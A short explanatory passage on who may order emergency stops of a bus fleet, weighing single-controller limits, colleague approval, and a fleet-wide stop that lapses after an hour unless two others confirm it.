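The number of people who must approve a stop can depend on how many machines it affects. For example, a bus controller could stop up to ten buses alone but need a colleague's approval to stop more. The controller could then respond immediately to a fire on one bus, but after a bad software update, all 300 might need to stop before the colleague answers. Alternatively, one person could stop the whole fleet at once, with an order that lapses after an hour unless two others confirm it. This is as fast as a single switch and limits how long a rogue controller can keep the fleet stopped. However, if the fault was real and the two others didn't confirm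 the order in time, the faulty buses would start moving again.
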